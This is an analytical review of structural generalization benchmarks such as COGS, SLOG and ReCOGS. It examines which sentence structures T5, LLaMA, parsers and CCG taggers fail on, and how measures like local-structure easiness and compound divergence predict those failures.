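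T5 is nearly as bad at the three types that SLOG inherited from COGS as it was on COGS, scoring 16.6%, 5.3% and 0.8% on them in SLOG, even though SLOG's training set contains some deeper nesting. These types account for 84% of its errors on COGS but 27% on SLOG, because SLOG also tests other structures that T5 can't handle.

The AM-Parser's errors on SLOG are more concentrated. Its three worst types contain 55% of them, and deleting those types raises its score from 70.8% to 84%. Li and colleagues trace one of these failures to the parser's design. In the questions about part of an embedded clause, the link between *what* and its verb has to cross another verb, but the version they tested can only build trees whose links don't cross. It therefore fails on all 1,000 of these items, however well its neural network is trained.

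T5 and LLaMA have almost the same overall score on SLOG but fail on different structures. T5 gets nearly all the questions about direct objects right and almost none of those about indirect objects, while LLaMA does poorly on direct objects and fairly well on indirect objects. The structures that cause the drop would therefore have to be listed separately for each model.

T5 may also be able to improve on deep center embedding, where it scored zero. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2024) gave T5 additional pretraining on artificial changes to sentence structure. Two versions of this pretraining raised T5's score on center embedding at depth 5 or more by 8 and 14 points, measured with a shorter logical form without variables.

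### Averages within a type

Many scores in the SLOG table are far from both 0% and 100%. Li and colleagues broke down the results for several types to find out whether such scores are averages over different patterns.

T5's 53.8% on prepositional phrases in the indirect object comes from three kinds of sentence:

- It gets 97.5% right on passives such as "A fish was given to a cat on the mat".
- It gets 50.5% right on "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat".
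- It gets 9.7% right on "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish".

In the last sentence, *the mat* comes between the verb and the fish, so the model has to link the two across it. The Transformers tend to link a verb to a nearby noun, which is also why they get the plate burning instead of the cake. The middle sentence has no such obstacle, so its low score needs another explanation. The most common error there is to read the fish as being on the mat. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have learned something like "attach the phrase to the noun right after the verb", which gives the right answer throughout the training data.

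When relative clauses replace the prepositional phrases, T5 scores 74.2%, 38.9% and 0.2% on the same three sentence patterns. This finer breakdown explains much of the variation in T5's scores, but many are still neither high nor low.

Length explains part of the loss on deep nesting. The longest logical form in the SLOG training data has 229 symbols, and the longest in the test data has 599. No Transformer got any deep nesting item right when the correct logical form was longer than 229 symbols. On the other items, T5 scored 37.0% for nested prepositional phrases and 17.7% for nested clauses. Its overall score on nested prepositional phrases was 16.6%, which implies that about 45% of those items had logical forms within the training length. Deleting the longer ones would raise T5's score on this type to 37.0%, still far below the 93.1% it gets at depth 3. Depth therefore seems to cause difficulty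 apart from length, although the remaining deeper sentences are still longer on average than those at depth 3.

The scoring rule also affects which types get low scores. The SLOG results above come from a version of exact match that ignores the order of a formula's parts and the numbering of its variables. Under plain exact match, T5 would score 23.4% overall instead of 40.6%. It would score 20.3% instead of 100% on questions about the subject of a passive verb, and 47.2% instead of 98.5% on questions about direct objects. An analyst using plain exact match would have counted both types among the structures responsible for the drop, although T5 got nearly all of their meanings right.

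Finally, a type's score can be an average over training runs that behave quite differently. The AM-Parser's 41.4% on questions about indirect objects has a standard deviation of 42.4 points, so the average may not be close to any single run's score. Li and colleagues report that the parser's accuracy on object questions ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed. The correct answers need grammatical types that are rare in the training data, and only some runs learned to predict them.

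### Two patterns behind 5,539 failures

In April 2026, Zichao Wei published *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, which presents a system whose scores within a type do divide cleanly. The paper reports another score of 41.4%, which comes from a mixture of items and has a standard deviation of zero over ten runs.

The system labels each word with one of 24 grammatical types instead of writing out a logical form. Fixed rules can then convert the types into a logical form. To assign the types, the system starts with BERT, a pretrained network that turns each word into a list of numbers, and keeps BERT's weights fixed. It reduces each word's numbers to one of 32 codes. A small network then repeatedly updates the code at each position based only on that position and its two neighbors, so information spreads one word at a time. After the last update, the system gives each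 word its type. It has about 81,000 trainable parameters.

Its types come from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), in which a word's type states what the word combines with and on which side. In a simplified notation, an intransitive verb such as *slept* has the type

`S\NP`

which means that it forms a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) on its left. A transitive verb such as *chased* has the type

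`(S\NP)/NP`

so it first takes a noun phrase on its right, the object, and then one on its left, the subject.

The system scored 67.3% on SLOG, a little below the AM-Parser's 70.8%, and varied by only 0.2 points between runs. It got every item right in nine of the 17 types in every run, and in two more types in nine of the ten runs. All the failures were in the other six types:

| Type of test item | Failures per 1,000 | Pattern that fails |
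|---|---|---|
| Question about direct object of a verb like *give* | 1,000 | Object extracted |
| Question about indirect object | 1,000 | Object extracted |
| Question about part of an embedded clause | 1,000 | Object extracted |
| Question containing a modified noun | 586 | Object extracted |
| Prepositional phrase in subject | 1,000 | Modifier on the subject side |
| Relative clause in subject | 953 | Modifier on the subject side |

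That makes 5,539 failures, which Wei attributes to two mechanisms. The first accounts for 3,586 failures and occurs when a question asks about an object of an active verb. The verb no longer has that object on its right, so it needs a shorter type. In "What did a mouse award to a girl?", the system would have to recognize that *award* is missing the thing awarded. The other 1,953 failures occur when a phrase or clause modifies the subject, so that the modified noun stands to the left of the verb.

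A middling score can come from mixing questions that a system always gets right with questions that it always gets wrong, as SLOG's questions with a modified noun show. SLOG puts "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" and "What did the cat on a table see?" in the same type because each contains a modified noun. Wei sorted the type's 1,000 items into ten groups by the role of the missing phrase, whether its verb is active or passive, and whether the sentence has a relative clause. The system got all 414 items right in the six groups that ask about the subject or use a passive verb, and none of the 586 in the four groups that ask about the object of an active verb. Its score of 41.4% is therefore the proportion of items that belong to the first six groups, and it would have been higher if the grammar had generated more questions about subjects.

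A finer division always moves scores toward 0% and 100%. If every item were its own type, each type would score either 0% or 100% in a single run, which would be uninformative. Wei's division is informative because one grammatical distinction separates 1,000 items without exception and also matches the system's results on the other question types. Wei chose the distinction after seeing the scores, but a perfect split of this size is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

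The explanation is weaker for relative clauses in the subject. The system got 47 of these items right, all with a main verb such as *hoped* that takes another clause. Wei says the relative clause in such sentences belongs to the embedded clause, not the main subject, but in the printed example, "The girl that the duck broke hoped that a cake was burned", it clearly modifies *the girl*, the subject of *hoped*. By the ordinary analysis, these 47 items are exceptions to the rule that the system fails on subject-side modifiers. They still form an identifiable group, but the mechanism doesn't explain why the system gets them right.

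Wei also attributes both mechanisms to gaps in the training data, saying that SLOG's training set is the same as that of COGS and contains no questions or relative clauses. But Li and colleagues describe training sentences of both kinds, and the 32,755 examples that Wei reports using match their enlarged set, not the 24,155 examples of COGS. It is also hard to see how the system could have learned the types for question words and relative clauses without any examples. This discrepancy doesn't affect the counts of successes and failures, but it does affect the explanation for the questions. "What did Emma see?" already has an active verb without its object, so this pattern was not entirely new.

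### The same failures under different labels

The division into types also affects how concentrated the system's errors appear. By SLOG's own labels, no type accounts for more than 18% of the 5,539 failures, because each type can have at most 1,000. The three worst types together account for 54%. By Wei's labels, one mechanism accounts for 65% of the same failures, in 21% of the items, and the other accounts for the remaining 35%, in 11% of the items.

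A broader label can cover the same share of the errors and still be less useful. The six question types together contain 6,000 items and the same 3,586 failures, apart from a few in one unusual run. "Questions" therefore also account for 65% of the errors, but deleting them all would discard 2,414 items that the system gets right, which the narrower label excludes.

Labels that suit one model may suit another poorly. Wei argues that CCG describes the benchmark's structure in finer detail than SLOG's labels do, regardless of the model tested. But CCG puts questions about direct objects and questions about indirect objects under the same mechanism, and T5 scores 98.5% on the first and 0.4% on the second, so SLOG's labels better separate T5's successes from its failures on these questions.

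In a single run on COGS, all of the system's errors came from one of the 21 types, prepositional phrases inside the subject. It scored 0% on that type, which has less than 5% of the items, and 100% on the other 20, for an overall score of 95.2%.

Wei counts an item as correct if the system predicts the right grammatical type for every word. Converting the correct types into logical forms gives the right links for 16,987 of the 17,000 test items, so scoring the logical forms instead changes the overall score by only about 0.1 points. But T5 has to write out the whole formula with its variable numbers, sometimes hundreds of symbols long, while Wei's system only labels each word, and fixed rules convert the labels into a logical form. This difference may partly explain the system's perfect scores on deep nesting, so comparing its scores with T5's can't separate better generalization from an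 easier output.

### When a better system fails elsewhere

Wei's July 2026 follow-up, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, replaces the repeated local updates with a standard parsing algorithm. The neural part only predicts each word's type, and fixed rules combine the types. Wei tested the system with BERT and DeBERTa-v3-large, a larger pretrained network. The table lists the generalization types with the biggest changes, again as percentages averaged over ten runs.

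| Type of test item | April system | July, with BERT | July, with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase in subject | 0.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Relative clause in subject | 4.7 | 61.9 | 52.0 |
| Question about direct object | 0.0 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Question about indirect object | 0.0 | 71.4 | 99.7 |
| Question containing a modified noun | 41.4 | 73.9 | 84.5 |
| Question about part of an embedded clause | 0.0 | 48.4 | 84.7 |
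| Nested clauses, depth 3 | 100.0 | 18.8 | 81.9 |
| Nested clauses, depth 5–12 | 100.0 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| Overall | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

With BERT, the overall score rose by 8.6 points, but the score on each of the two types with nested clauses fell by more than 80 points. Those two types had no errors in April and now account for 40% of all errors. Deleting the "hard" structures from SLOG based on the April results would have kept the ones the new system handles worst.

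The accuracy losses also vary widely between runs. With BERT, the standard deviation on both types with nested clauses is more than 34 points. Even with DeBERTa, one run scored 2.7% on nested clauses of depth 3, where the average was 81.9%. The results no longer divide cleanly into complete success and complete failure, and the April system's repeated updates are also gone, although the grammatical types are almost the same.

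Wei argues from the scores by type that the new system's gains come from encoding direction, meaning whether a word combines to its left or its right. The AM-Parser's rules don't encode it. On the five types that move a modifier or change which phrase a relative clause extracts, the new system with BERT beats the AM-Parser by 29.9 points on average. On the six nesting types, where direction should not matter, it is 31.9 points worse.

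However, one or two types account for most of each average. Relative clauses with an extracted indirect object, on which the AM-Parser scores 0%, contribute 96.9 of the 149.4 points that the new system gains over the five types. Without that type, the average gain is 13.1 points. The two types with nested clauses account for 85% of the loss on the nesting types. The sign of the difference fits Wei's argument on all eleven types, but the size of the averages depends mainly on these three. The two systems also differ in how they were trained and in how they turn types into logical forms. Wei acknowledges this and argues that one can't remove direction from CCG for a controlled comparison, because its rules depend on it throughout.

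The general-purpose language models in the July comparison are still T5 and the first LLaMA, with the scores of about 40% that Li and colleagues published in 2023. Both models are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence of how a 2026 language model would do on SLOG. The withheld structures might also have appeared in a newer model's pretraining text, as they might have in T5's and LLaMA's. Li and colleagues suggest that center embedding beyond three levels may be an exception, because it is so rare in ordinary text that even a large pretraining corpus may contain very few examples.

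## Predicting failures from structures missing in training

The COGS and SLOG training sets leave out structures that were chosen in advance. For other datasets, an analyst can look for missing structures by comparing every test item with the training set. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin, Gupta and Berant, 2022) uses this comparison to predict which test items will be hard. An item is expected to be hard if its correct output contains a small structure that never occurs in the training outputs, unless training contains something similar. The prediction uses only the correct output and the training set, not the model's answer.

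### From a program to an easiness score

The outputs in these datasets are programs, formulas that a computer can run to get an answer. In the style of COVR, one of the datasets, "there is a dog or there is a cat" becomes

`or(exists(find(dog)), exists(find(cat)))`

The method turns this program into a graph with one node for each symbol. Edges link each function to its arguments (parent to child) and link neighboring arguments of the same function (siblings). An extra root node sits above the outermost function. A local structure is a connected piece of the graph with two to four nodes. The two-node structures are parent-child pairs, such as or–exists, and pairs of neighboring siblings. Larger ones include a chain of parent, child and grandchild, and a parent with two neighboring children.

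Two structures can be similar only if they have the same shape and differ in at most one symbol. Identical structures have a similarity of 1. If one symbol differs, the similarity depends on whether the two symbols occur in the same surroundings in training. The method lists each symbol's parents, children, left siblings and right siblings. For each kind of neighbor, it divides the number of symbols that the two lists share by the number that appear in either, then averages the results, skipping any kind of neighbor that neither symbol has. The easiness of a program is then

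`easiness = min over structures s in the program of [ max over structures t in training of similarity(s, t) ]`

The maximum is the similarity between a structure and its closest match in training. The minimum is the lowest of these values across the item's structures, so the item's predicted difficulty depends only on its least familiar structure.

Suppose the training set consists of these two programs:

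`and(exists(find(dog)), exists(find(cat)))`

`or(none(find(dog)), none(find(cat)))`

Of the two-node structures in the test program, only or–exists is missing from training. Its closest matches in training are and–exists and or–none. The symbols *and* and *or* have the same parent, the root, but no children in common, and neither has siblings, so their similarity is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. *Exists* and *none* share their only child, *find*, but no parents or siblings, so their similarity is 1/4. The best match for or–exists is therefore 0.5, which is also the easiness of the whole program, since every other structure has a match of 1.

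Adding `and(none(find(dog)), exists(find(cat)))` to the training set means that *and* and *or* share one of two distinct children. This raises both their similarity and the easiness of the test program to (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The pair or–exists is still missing, but training now contains more evidence that *or* behaves like *and*.

### Do different models fail on the same items?

Bogin and colleagues tested the rule on five datasets: COVR, with generated sentences about objects in images; two versions of Overnight, one with generated sentences and one with human paraphrases; Schema2QA, with generated database questions; and ATIS, with people's questions about flights. They chose datasets on which models do well after a random split, so that most errors would come from new combinations. For most datasets, they replaced names and numbers in the programs with placeholders and divided the resulting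 templates at random between training and test. For COVR, they made 124 splits, each withholding certain combinations of grammar rules. They fine-tuned T5 and BART, in two sizes each, on every split.

At least three of the four models were all right or all wrong on 93.1% to 96.4% of the items, depending on the dataset. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model gets about 87% of the COVR items right, and four unrelated models with that accuracy would agree this way on about 92% of the items by chance, compared with the observed 94.5%. Agreement among all four models is more informative, since it ranges from 75.3% to 86.8%, while Bogin and colleagues calculate that chance would give 15.8% to 57.1%. Difficulty therefore seems to depend mostly on the item and the training data, at least for these two fairly similar families of models.

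### How well the rule predicts failure

To check the rule, they labeled an item easy if most of the models got it right and hard if most got it wrong, leaving out items on which the models split evenly. They then measured how well the easiness scores separate the two groups, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen easy item has a higher score than a randomly chosen hard one, counting equal scores as half. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means that every easy item scores higher than every hard one.

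| Basis of the prediction | COVR | Overnight, generated | Overnight, paraphrased | Schema2QA | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures of 2 nodes | 93.3 | 84.6 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| Structures of up to 3 nodes | 93.1 | 91.0 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
| Structures of up to 4 nodes | 92.1 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| Structures of 2 nodes, ignoring similarity | 85.1 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
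| Neighboring symbols in the written program | 88.5 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Program length | 49.7 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 47.4 |

With the best structure size for each dataset, the AUC ranges from 78.4% to 93.3%. Choosing the size after seeing the results makes the rule look slightly better than it is, but a fixed limit of three nodes still gives 74.8% to 93.1%. Similarity hardly helps on the other datasets but helps a lot on COVR, whose splits often put some members of a group of similar symbols in training and the rest in the test set.

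Program length barely helps predict failures here, unlike on SLOG's deep nesting items. This study's splits weren't designed to make the test programs longer, so length had less chance to affect accuracy.

The position of the errors gives more direct evidence. In one COVR item, the pair or–exists was missing from training, and all four models wrote the program correctly up to the point where *exists* should come next. One T5 model then wrote *there*, and one BART model wrote *ists*. These errors look more like trouble with the notation than a misunderstanding of the sentence. Among wrong outputs for COVR items with a missing two-node structure, 76.5% had their first error at a symbol that completes such a structure. The figure was 45.1% for ATIS, 31.8% for Schema2QA and 28.4% for Overnight, so most wrong outputs on those three datasets had their first error elsewhere.

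The rule also works for the LSTM, an older kind of network. When Bogin and colleagues used an LSTM in place of the part of the model that writes the program, the best AUC was between 72.8% and 85.8% on every dataset except Schema2QA, where it was 60.9%.

### Withholding similar structures on purpose

If missing structures cause the failures, then removing structures from training should lower accuracy. To test this, Bogin and colleagues started from a two-node structure, gathered all the structures similar to it, and put every program containing any of them into the test set. They kept every individual symbol in training and limited the test set to 30% of the program templates. They also discarded splits that were too easy according to their rule. The table gives mean accuracy (%) ± standard deviation over all splits and models.

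| What the split withholds from training | COVR | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| A group of similar two-node structures | 32.8 ± 43.6 | 23.1 ± 33.6 |
| The same, using only parent-child pairs | 19.7 ± 34.6 | 8.4 ± 15.8 |
| A random half of such a group of parent-child pairs | 92.6 ± 20.0 | 38.6 ± 32.4 |
| Random program templates | 94.6 ± 21.7 | 54.2 ± 25.7 |

Withholding groups of parent-child pairs lowers accuracy by 74.9 points on COVR and 45.8 on Overnight, compared with withholding random templates. Leaving half of each group in the training set almost eliminates the loss on COVR, which supports the idea that a missing structure does little harm if the training set contains a similar one. On Overnight, the same change recovers only about two thirds of the loss.

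Accuracy varies widely around these averages. In the cell with a mean of 32.8%, the standard deviation is 43.6 points, close to the maximum of about 47 that would occur if every score were either 0% or 100%. Most scores in that cell must therefore be near 0% or 100%, so the models handled roughly a third of the cases almost perfectly, although the rule had predicted that they would be hard. The averages also cover few splits, with 11 for that cell and 4 for the parent-child version on COVR.

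### Compound divergence

An earlier measure predicts the difficulty of a whole test set instead of individual items. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, generated 239,357 questions, mostly about films, with matching database queries, and recorded the grammar rules behind each one. They call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. A good test of new combinations should contain the same atoms as the training set, in similar proportions, but very different compounds. If p is a compound's share of all compounds in training and q its share in the test, then

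`compound divergence = 1 − sum over compounds of p^0.1 × q^0.9`

Because the exponent on p is small, a compound missing from training raises the divergence much more than a rare one does. Suppose there are only two compounds, X and Y, and the test set contains 10% X and 90% Y. If training contains 90% X and 10% Y, the divergence is 0.15. If training contains no Y, the divergence is 0.87.

Keysers and colleagues moved questions between training and test to make splits with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and almost no difference in atoms. Three kinds of network, trained from scratch, scored 97% to 99% on a random split but 15% to 19% on these splits. Across many splits of varying divergence, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test items accounted for 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020), a later study of the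 same questions, notes that accuracy also falls with compound divergence for networks designed to handle new combinations.

Bogin and colleagues compared their rule with a version of compound divergence from *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) that takes the compounds from the output programs and so doesn't need the grammar. They averaged the easiness scores in each split and correlated the averages with the models' mean accuracy. With two-node structures, the correlation was 0.79 on COVR and 0.84 on Overnight, compared with 0.36 and 0.60 for compound divergence.

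Part of this advantage may come from how Bogin and colleagues calculated divergence. They report using an exponent of 0.5 for compounds, but Keysers and colleagues used 0.5 only for atoms. In the example with X and Y, an exponent of 0.5 would give divergences of 0.40 and 0.68 instead of 0.15 and 0.87, so the measure would distinguish less sharply between a rare compound and a missing one. The splits also differ. Keysers and colleagues designed theirs to vary compound divergence while keeping the atoms nearly constant, which created the best conditions for finding a strong relationship between compound divergence and accuracy.

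### Many missing structures or a few?

Neither measure shows whether a few structures cause most of the accuracy drop. The easiness score records how familiar the worst-matched structure is, but not which structure it is. Suppose a model fails on 1,000 items. All of them might contain or–exists, or each might contain a different missing pair. The AUC could be the same in both cases, but only in the first would deleting a single structure restore the score. Compound divergence gives even less detail because it adds up all the compounds into one number for the whole test.

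The AUC for COVR covers 62,000 test items from 124 splits. Different splits withhold different combinations of rules, so the AUC covers many missing structures by design. Within a single split, the researchers choose how many structures to withhold, so a concentrated drop there may only reflect that choice. To measure concentration, an analyst would have to record the worst-matched structure for every item and calculate each structure's share of the drop. As on SLOG, the shares would also depend on how the structures are labeled, such as whether or–exists and or–most count as one structure or two.

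Local structures also can't explain every failure on SLOG. A phrase nested twelve levels deep repeats the same small pieces as a phrase nested four levels deep, so if the vocabulary is familiar, both would count as easy under the rule. But T5 failed on most of the phrases nested more than four levels deep.

### Later tests with larger language models

The rule requires a complete list of the training outputs, which outsiders don't have for most large language models. Researchers can still apply it to examples they supply themselves. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) did this in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Without fine-tuning it, they put up to 24 solved examples from a training set into each prompt. They tested two ways of choosing the examples and found that the items Codex failed with both were also the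 hardest for a fine-tuned T5, and more often contained a local structure missing from the training set.

However, the same missing structures can do much less harm to a larger model. On ten COVR splits that each withhold a set of local structures, the fine-tuned T5 scored 21.5%, while Codex scored 69.4% with randomly chosen examples. When Levy and colleagues used the correct program to choose examples that together covered as many of its structures as possible, Codex reached 83.2%. Choosing the examples most similar to the correct program gave only 35.4%. None of these prompts could include the withheld structures, so the gain came from better coverage of the other structures. In practice, the correct program is unknown, and choosing examples to cover the structures that T5 predicted gave 64.4%, which is worse than choosing at random.

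Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested a related method on seven language models. They chose examples that together covered as many words in the test input as possible, matching words by their meaning in context. With Codex, their method beat choosing the most similar examples by an average of 17 points in tests of new combinations. This shows that coverage helps, but the method doesn't identify missing program structures, so the result is only indirect evidence for the rule.

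Outside semantic parsing, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (*Faith and Fate*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication and on a puzzle about choosing numbers from a list. They represented each solution as a graph of intermediate steps and counted how often each part of the graph had occurred in training. Parts of correct solutions had occurred significantly more often than parts of wrong ones. But they took these graphs from the model's own output. If matching a part requires the same numbers, a miscalculated step can't match anything in correct training data, so parts of wrong solutions would have lower counts even if familiarity had no effect on accuracy.

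More recent work supports the role of similarity. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) finds that success on new combinations depends on how many training contexts show that two fragments are interchangeable, much as the extra program in the worked example made *or* look more like *and*. Language models still do worse as test items move further from the training data. In *CompoST* (2025), a test of writing database queries, when the input lacked some of the necessary information, the best fine-tuned or prompted result was an F1 of 0.45 on the easy set and 0.09 on the hard one. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that language models have limited ability to combine learned sentence structures in new ways.

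Researchers have been able to search the pretraining data of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on combinations of objects that never occur together in that data, and finds that success depends on how often each object occurs by itself. The easiness rule would not capture this difference, because it depends only on whether a structure occurs in training, not how often.

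## Experiments that change the output format or the training data

A structure missing from the training data may also add an unfamiliar symbol to the output, make the output longer, or require an order of symbols that never occurs in training. To find out which of these matters, some studies of COGS rewrite the answers a model has to produce and retrain it. Others add training examples that still lack the structure being tested.

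### Removing symbols that carry no meaning

COGS writes a variable such as x_3 as three symbols: an x, an underscore and a number. Only the number distinguishes one variable from another, so Wu and colleagues began by deleting the other two symbols from every logical form. They then trained small Transformers and LSTMs from scratch, with 20 random seeds for each version.

In one lexical type, a name such as *Paula* occurs in training only as an isolated word but appears in the test as an object, as in "James rolled Paula". The deletion raised the Transformer's score on this type from 62.4% to 81.1%. Wu and colleagues explain the gain by counting pairs of neighboring symbols. In the original training outputs, an x comes right after a comma 44,846 times, while *Emma*, the most common name, does so only 4,279 times. A model that has learned these frequencies will tend to write a variable where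 the correct output has a name. Without the x, many different numbers follow the comma, so no single symbol dominates.

The same deletion raised the Transformer's overall score only from 81.3% to 83.6% and did not significantly change its scores on the structural types. If those scores stayed exactly the same, improving the notation concentrated the errors further, raising the structural types' share from 74% to about 85%.

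Kim and Linzen had already found something similar when they replaced the single training example for each tested word with examples in 100 different contexts. On common nouns that appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test, the accuracy of their two LSTMs rose from 28% and 51% to 98% and 97%. But on nested clauses and nested prepositional phrases, no model exceeded 2% with either training set.

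### Longer training examples for nested sentences

Deleting symbols can't help with the high variable numbers that long nested sentences need. A network learns a separate set of internal values for each number, so if 47 is the highest number in training, the values for 48 are still random at test time. Many Transformers also learn separate values for each position in a sentence, so the values for positions that never appeared in training are still random too.

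Wu and colleagues supplied the missing variable numbers by joining existing training examples into longer ones, combining their logical forms and renumbering the variables. The enlarged training set had long sentences and high variable numbers but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these longer examples, both kinds of network did far better on nested clauses and nested prepositional phrases than the best published systems in the comparison. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier failure came from length.

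A translation study suggests this conclusion is too broad. In *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation*, Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2024) paired English sentences like those of COGS and SLOG with Japanese translations produced by hand-written rules. Their training set included sentences with nesting depths of 1, 2 and 4. They trained a Transformer from scratch and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2, with and without training data that included joined sentences longer than any in the test. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct translations.

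| Type of sentence | Transformer | Transformer, joined examples | Llama 2 | Llama 2, joined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested clauses, depth 3 | 53.1 | 79.8 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| Nested clauses, depth 5–6 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 59.2 | 82.0 |
| Nested prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 49.4 | 71.5 | 91.1 | 95.8 |
| Nested prepositional phrases, depth 5–6 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 59.2 | 81.8 |
| Center embedding, depth 3 | 31.3 | 73.3 | 94.9 | 96.0 |
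| Center embedding, depth 5–6 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 56.8 | 75.9 |

The joined examples helped in every row, but the Transformer still got about 90% of the deeper sentences wrong. Japanese translations contain no variable numbers, so joining sentences can't supply missing ones. This Transformer also represents the distance between words instead of learning values for each position. Much of the improvement on COGS may therefore have come from showing the network symbols and positions it had never seen. The translation results show that greater depth can cause errors even when it brings no new lengths or variable numbers.

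Joining examples also raised Llama 2's score from 63.1% to 84.3% on deeply nested clauses that were shorter than the longest ordinary training sentence, so the benefit did not come only from teaching the models to handle length.

### Modifiers inside the subject

The notation might explain the failures on "The cake on the plate burned", though length can't. In the COGS training set, phrases like "on the plate" follow the verb, so their variables always have fairly high numbers. The part of the formula that attaches such a phrase to its noun also never comes first after the list of nouns with "the", but in the test it has to. Wu and colleagues checked the outputs of models trained on the original data, and none put this part first.

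The experiments tested three additions to the training set. The first moves a modified object to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", in 5% of the examples with a prepositional phrase. The second puts one to three copies of the filler word "um" into some sentences, which shifts the variable numbers without changing the meaning. The third adds modifiers built on participles, such as "painting the spaceship", to both subjects and objects.

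The participles come in two versions. COGS uses the label `nmod` to attach a prepositional phrase to a noun. In the harder version, participles get a new label, `acl`, so the logical form of "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" contains

`leaf.acl.paint(x_1, x_4)`

In the easy version, participles use `nmod` as well. The table gives the accuracy on prepositional phrases inside the subject, in percent.

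| Added to the training set | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Objects moved to the front | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Objects moved to the front, and filler words | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Participles, harder version | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| Participles, easy version | 88.7 | 82.7 |

Wu and colleagues treat all of these changes as ways to remove an artifact of the notation, and conclude that variable naming is the main cause of the zeros. But the participles could also have helped by giving the models information about English that the original training set lacks.

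Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, tested these explanations against each other by putting the participles only in subjects. If the participles help by linking modifiers to low variable numbers and to the start of the formula, participles in subjects should be enough. In the harder version, the Transformer scored 32.0% with participles in both positions and 0.2% with participles only in subjects, so this gain can't come from the numbering or order of the formula. Apparently, the model must be trained on the same kind of modifier in both positions before it handles modified subjects and modified objects alike.

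In the easy version, position made little difference. Accuracy was 83.8% with participles in both positions and 81.8% with participles in subjects only. Moisio and colleagues explain that the shared label makes *painting* equivalent to another preposition in the logical form. The training set then has subjects with the tested kind of phrase, and only the words *in*, *on* and *beside* are new in that position. The easy version therefore tests lexical rather than structural generalization, and its 82.7% comes mainly from supplying the missing evidence.

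Moving grammatical objects and adding filler words gives a better estimate of the notation's effect, about 20 points for the Transformer. Even this estimate doesn't isolate that effect, because a sentence that begins with "The box in the tent" also shows the model that a modified noun can come before the verb.

### ReCOGS remains difficult

ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, combines shorter variable names, joined examples, moved objects and filler words, but leaves out the participles. It also gives variables random numbers that no longer match word positions, and includes five differently numbered copies of each original training example. The training set grows from 24,155 examples to 135,547. The scoring rule accepts any consistent renaming of the variables and any order of the parts.

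Both networks still scored near 100% on the ID test. On prepositional phrases inside the subject, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. The Transformer had scored 20.5% in the COGS format with moved objects and filler words, under a stricter scoring rule. Wu and colleagues found that both networks did much better on ReCOGS when the variables kept their original numbers. In COGS, a model can find a variable's number from a word's position, and random numbers remove this shortcut. The COGS notation makes some parts of the task harder and others easier.

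Because no output format is neutral, researchers may be tempted to keep reformatting the answers until the scores rise. A reviewer raised this worry with Wu and colleagues, who accept the risk but argue that reformatting can still be informative if every new formula means exactly the same as the old one. Failures that persist across many such formats would then be more likely to reflect a real limitation.

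Keeping the meaning the same is harder than it looks. Qiu and colleagues (2022) had published a version of COGS without variables, on which models score much better. In that version, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes

`need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`

Wu and colleagues point out that this formula mentions a zebra twice without linking the two mentions, so it would be true even if one zebra needed a different zebra to walk. Part of what COGS is supposed to test is whether a model can track who does what. The format removes that difficulty, so some of the improvement is illusory.

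### Trees, word classes and answers in English

Yao and Koller removed the logical forms altogether and made three versions of COGS with other outputs. In the first, the model must output a sentence's syntax tree as a bracketed string. In the second, it must output only the class of each word, such as noun, verb or preposition. In the third, it is given a sentence and a question about it, such as "What was burned?", and must answer with part of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct outputs for pretrained T5 and BART on the same types of sentence.

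| Output | Model | Phrase inside subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | BART | 0 | 9 | 22 | 99 |
| Syntax tree | T5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 99 |
| Word classes | BART | 0 | 6 | 19 | 98 |
| Word classes | T5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 98 |
| Answer in English | BART | 99 | 59 | 69 | 95 |
| Answer in English | T5 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 100 |

Trees and word classes have no variables to number, yet the models fail on the same three types as before. Calculated from rounded scores, these types account for about 94% of T5's errors on trees and 89% on word classes, compared with 84% on logical forms. Variable numbering therefore can't fully explain the concentrated drop.

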